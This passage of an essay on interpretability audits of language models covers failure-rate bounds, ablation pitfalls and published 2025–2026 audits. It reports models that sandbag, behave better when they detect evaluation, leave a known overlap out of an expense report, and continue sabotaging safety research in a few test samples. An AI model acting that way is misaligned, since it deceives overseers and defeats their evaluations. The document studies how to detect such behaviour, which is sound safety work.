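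If someone selects the inputs, no such factor exists. An attacker who finds one failing input can use it every time, which makes the failure rate 100 per cent. That input's probability in deployment is then 1, however rare it was in testing, so the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ is $1/P(x)$, which has no upper limit. The tests would have to show that $F$ is empty, which they can't do. An input with a probability of one in a million has a 0.03 per cent chance of appearing among 300 tests, so the tests would almost certainly miss a rare trigger like the one that linked two otherwise independent bits. A dataset certificate doesn't help, since it covers only edits to the search data.

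More testing helps in the first two cases but not in the third:

| Clean tests | Deployment matches testing | No input more than 20 times as frequent | Someone selects the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20% | No bound |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% | No bound |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | No bound |

If attackers supply only some of the inputs, the overall failure rate still has an upper bound. Suppose they supply 5 per cent and the rest match the testing distribution. At worst every attack succeeds, so the failure rate is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 per cent. That bound may not be low enough if a single successful attack does serious harm.

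The bound of 1 per cent is also easy to misread when X is rare. If X happens on one input in a thousand, the failure rate can't exceed 0.1 per cent, so the claim passes even if the part is never active. X would not happen in about 74 per cent of samples of 300 inputs. To show that the part misses at most 1 per cent of the occurrences of X, the auditor needs 300 inputs on which X happens, with the part active on all of them. Collecting these from ordinary use would take about 300,000 inputs and another way of recognising X. Provoking X deliberately is quicker, but the provoked cases may differ from natural ones, and the auditor again needs a limit on how much they differ.

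The tests must also be independent. Suppose the auditor writes 30 prompts and rewords each one ten times. If all versions of a prompt pass or fail together, there are effectively only 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5 per cent.

### Why "only here" is the hardest claim

An experimenter needs only one reliable effect to show that a part contributes to X, but has to rule out every other part and every combination of them to show that X happens only in that part. A network with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

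Testing combinations is necessary because ablating one part at a time can mislead in both directions:

| How the network produces X | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | X disappears | X remains | X disappears |
| A or B, either being enough | X remains | X remains | X disappears |
| A and B together | X disappears | X disappears | X disappears |

An auditor who ablates only A can't distinguish the first row from the third. In the second row, an auditor who ablates each part separately would conclude that neither matters.

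#### Backup mechanisms

When one part of a language model is ablated, other parts often compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied factual recall and found that ablating one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined individual attention heads on the full range of text used in pretraining. It found some self-repair in many later layers of several models, but the repair was imperfect and noisy, and the amount varied between heads. Ablation alone doesn't show whether the compensating part was already producing X before the ablation.

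In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that in many cases nothing takes over. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they identified one or two core neurons and replaced their activations with those from a matching statement that had the opposite answer. This reduced the models' preference for the right answer by 53 to 57 per cent. In the Gemma model, a score that combined the preference on true and false statements fell from 9.50 to 4.38. The rest of the network therefore still favoured the right answer on average, even though the core neurons carried the signal for the wrong one. This is strong evidence against a claim that the core neurons alone determine the model's answer.

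The team then changed the core's signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 other neurons and directions contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the core has its normal signal, 0 when it has none, and −1 when it has the signal of the opposite statement. The constant "own" is what the unit contributes without the core's signal. If $\gamma$ is negative, the unit opposes the core whenever the core is active, even without any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues found 52 such units, which they call counterweights, and 16 units that reinforce the core. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at doses halfway between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

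A counterweight can look like a backup when a part is ablated. Suppose the part adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and the counterweight subtracts 3 in response. Ablating the part also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. A backup that added 3 after the ablation would cause the same drop.

If this account is right, auditors can look for counterweights before they ablate anything, and a small loss after ablation need not mean that a second part can do the job. The evidence is fairly narrow, because most of it comes from one task and the team chose the units because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. But the team also found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, where seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights. Neither result rules out true backups elsewhere.

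The dose scale also shows why zeroing a neuron can fail to remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. The value with no signal is the midpoint, 4, which is 2 units from either activation. Zero is 4 units from the midpoint, on the "false" side. Zeroing the neuron on a true statement therefore gives a dose of −2, which is twice the opposite signal. On a false statement it gives a dose of 2, which doubles the correct signal. An auditor who zeroes this neuron to remove its information would instead mislead the model on true statements and help it on false ones.

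#### Shared work and misleading names

Parts also share work, as the code neurons that carry some of a model's mathematics do. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that knowledge and capabilities may belong to large, overlapping mechanisms. In that case, X would not be confined to one small part, and any cut that contained all of X would also contain much else. The review also notes that methods for finding circuits handle backup components and components that work against the task badly, because they select for whatever improves performance.

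The name of a part can make a claim sound stronger than its evidence. Researchers who find a feature by comparing deceptive and honest transcripts will probably call it a deception feature. But it may respond to something else the deceptive transcripts share, such as talk of money, and the model may deceive people about other things without using this feature. A fairer test would check the feature on honest text about money and deceptive text about something else.

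The data also limit which parts a search can find. The review cites a comparison in which sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them. So if someone finds only one feature for X in a dictionary, there may be others that the dictionary could not represent.

### How auditors used internals in 2025 and 2026

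In published audits, researchers have mostly used a model's internals to investigate behaviour they already suspected. Most of the examples here concern Anthropic's models, and other laboratories may work differently.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports an exercise in which a blue team had to detect models that deliberately underperformed. The blue team didn't use sparse autoencoders, because training them for every model would have taken too much time and effort. In a later analysis of two of the models, some of the most active features looked suspicious, but the researchers still disagreed about whether sparse autoencoders would have helped. The blue team couldn't compare the models with the originals, features from autoencoders trained on different models don't generally correspond, and a suspicious feature could have led the team to accuse an innocent model.

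The internals section of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, also from 2025, compares the model's representations at different stages of training and reports how its behaviour changed when Anthropic suppressed its representations of being in an evaluation. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also tried activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations), attribution graphs (maps of how features influence each other and the output) and sparse autoencoder features.

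The suppression experiment comes closest to testing a part. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as reporting modest increases in some misaligned behaviour after suppression, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Perhaps the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, in which case the tests make it look safer than it is. Or perhaps wondering whether a request is a test helps it recognise misuse, and it would do the same in real use. Either way, the result supports only the claim that the suppressed representations contribute to the behaviour.

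Anthropic also used the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the method detected this in more than 5 per cent of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model rarely mentioned it in most of them. Training rewards descriptions for accurate reconstruction, not faithfulness, so the team checked its case studies with other methods.

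Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a larger investigation of this kind. An automated investigator read the descriptions alongside transcripts that behavioural monitors had flagged. In one expense-auditing task, the model noticed that it might count a charge twice and wrote that it would mention the overlap. The descriptions of its activations at that point included the idea that the grader probably wouldn't care, although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model then left the overlap out of its final report.

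This approach can help explain a suspicious transcript, but it can't establish that nothing is wrong in the others. Nobody examined the transcripts that the monitors didn't flag, so the investigation doesn't test whether an absence of warning signs in the activations means good behaviour. The activations also came from an earlier snapshot of the model than the one Anthropic released. Applying the findings to the released model assumes that the representations persisted through the rest of training.

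The same card includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of whether the model would sabotage safety research. The model continued sabotage that was already under way in 2 of 1,482 samples. If the samples were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.42 per cent, and a shift factor of 20 would raise it to 8.5 per cent. But the institute also reports that the model can reliably tell these tests from real use when asked. This means that real inputs contain clues the test inputs lack, though some of the difference may be in the kind of task. We therefore have no basis for a factor of 20 or any other number. The institute says it can't be confident the results represent behaviour in deployment.

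Anthropic's overall risk judgements seem to depend mainly on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the assessment at "low" and referred to the company's August risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, on matters such as covert capabilities, known misalignment and the chance of stopping harm in time. None is about a part of a model, though evidence from internals could enter through the alignment assessment that supports one of them. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tested Opus 5.5's capabilities through its API and did not try to assess its alignment.

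None of the audit conclusions described here depended on a modular cut. The text descriptions cover a whole activation vector and don't assume that any piece of it is separate. The suppression experiments target particular representations, but their conclusions hold even if other representations are involved. The instability of circuits and features therefore doesn't undermine these audits. The audits also don't show that anyone can approve a model by inspecting one part.

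### Using partial evidence

Sharkey and colleagues argue that auditors can already use a network's internals despite these problems. A shallow description based on correlations can still point to something worrying, and an auditor may need to understand only the components that matter on suspicious inputs. The auditor can then check the resulting hypothesis in other ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some support for this. On a benchmark that tested how well automated agents could investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those that could read the model's activations as text did better than the baselines. They could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

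The case against relying on such evidence is that nobody knows how much it misses. The review acknowledges that it is hard to validate whether learned features capture every concerning pattern of reasoning. A method that succeeds on misalignment that researchers planted may do much worse on misalignment that arose on its own.

Suppose, for example, that an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden harmful behaviour, and uses a test that detects 60 per cent of such models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. A positive result raises the probability to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09), or 40 per cent, which easily justifies further investigation. A negative result lowers it to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.81), or 4.7 per cent. But if the test detects only 10 per cent of models with this particular behaviour, it flags them no more often than the others, and the probability stays at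 10 per cent whatever the result.

Auditors can check a positive result by testing the model's behaviour, but a negative result gives them nothing specific to test. They can therefore reasonably use unstable or incomplete parts to decide where to look, but not to declare a model safe because a part is inactive.

### What to report

An audit claim that depends on a cut should come with:

- Units: what the parts consist of, how many there are, and which data and search settings produced them.
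- Measure: what counts as X and as a quiet part, which replacement values the ablations used, and how much interaction between parts the claim allows.
- Null model: what the same procedure finds with shuffled labels, random parts of the same size or an untrained network.
- Contexts tested: how many independent inputs, where they came from, how different deployment may be, and which snapshot of the model. If the report calls the parts stable, it should give the overlap between repeated searches and the threshold, such as the tentative 0.8 for the Jaccard index.
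- Worst case found: the input or combination of ablations that did most damage to the claim, and how hard anyone searched for a worse one.
- Abstentions: the parts the method could not classify, the inputs the auditor left out, and the behaviours nobody tested.
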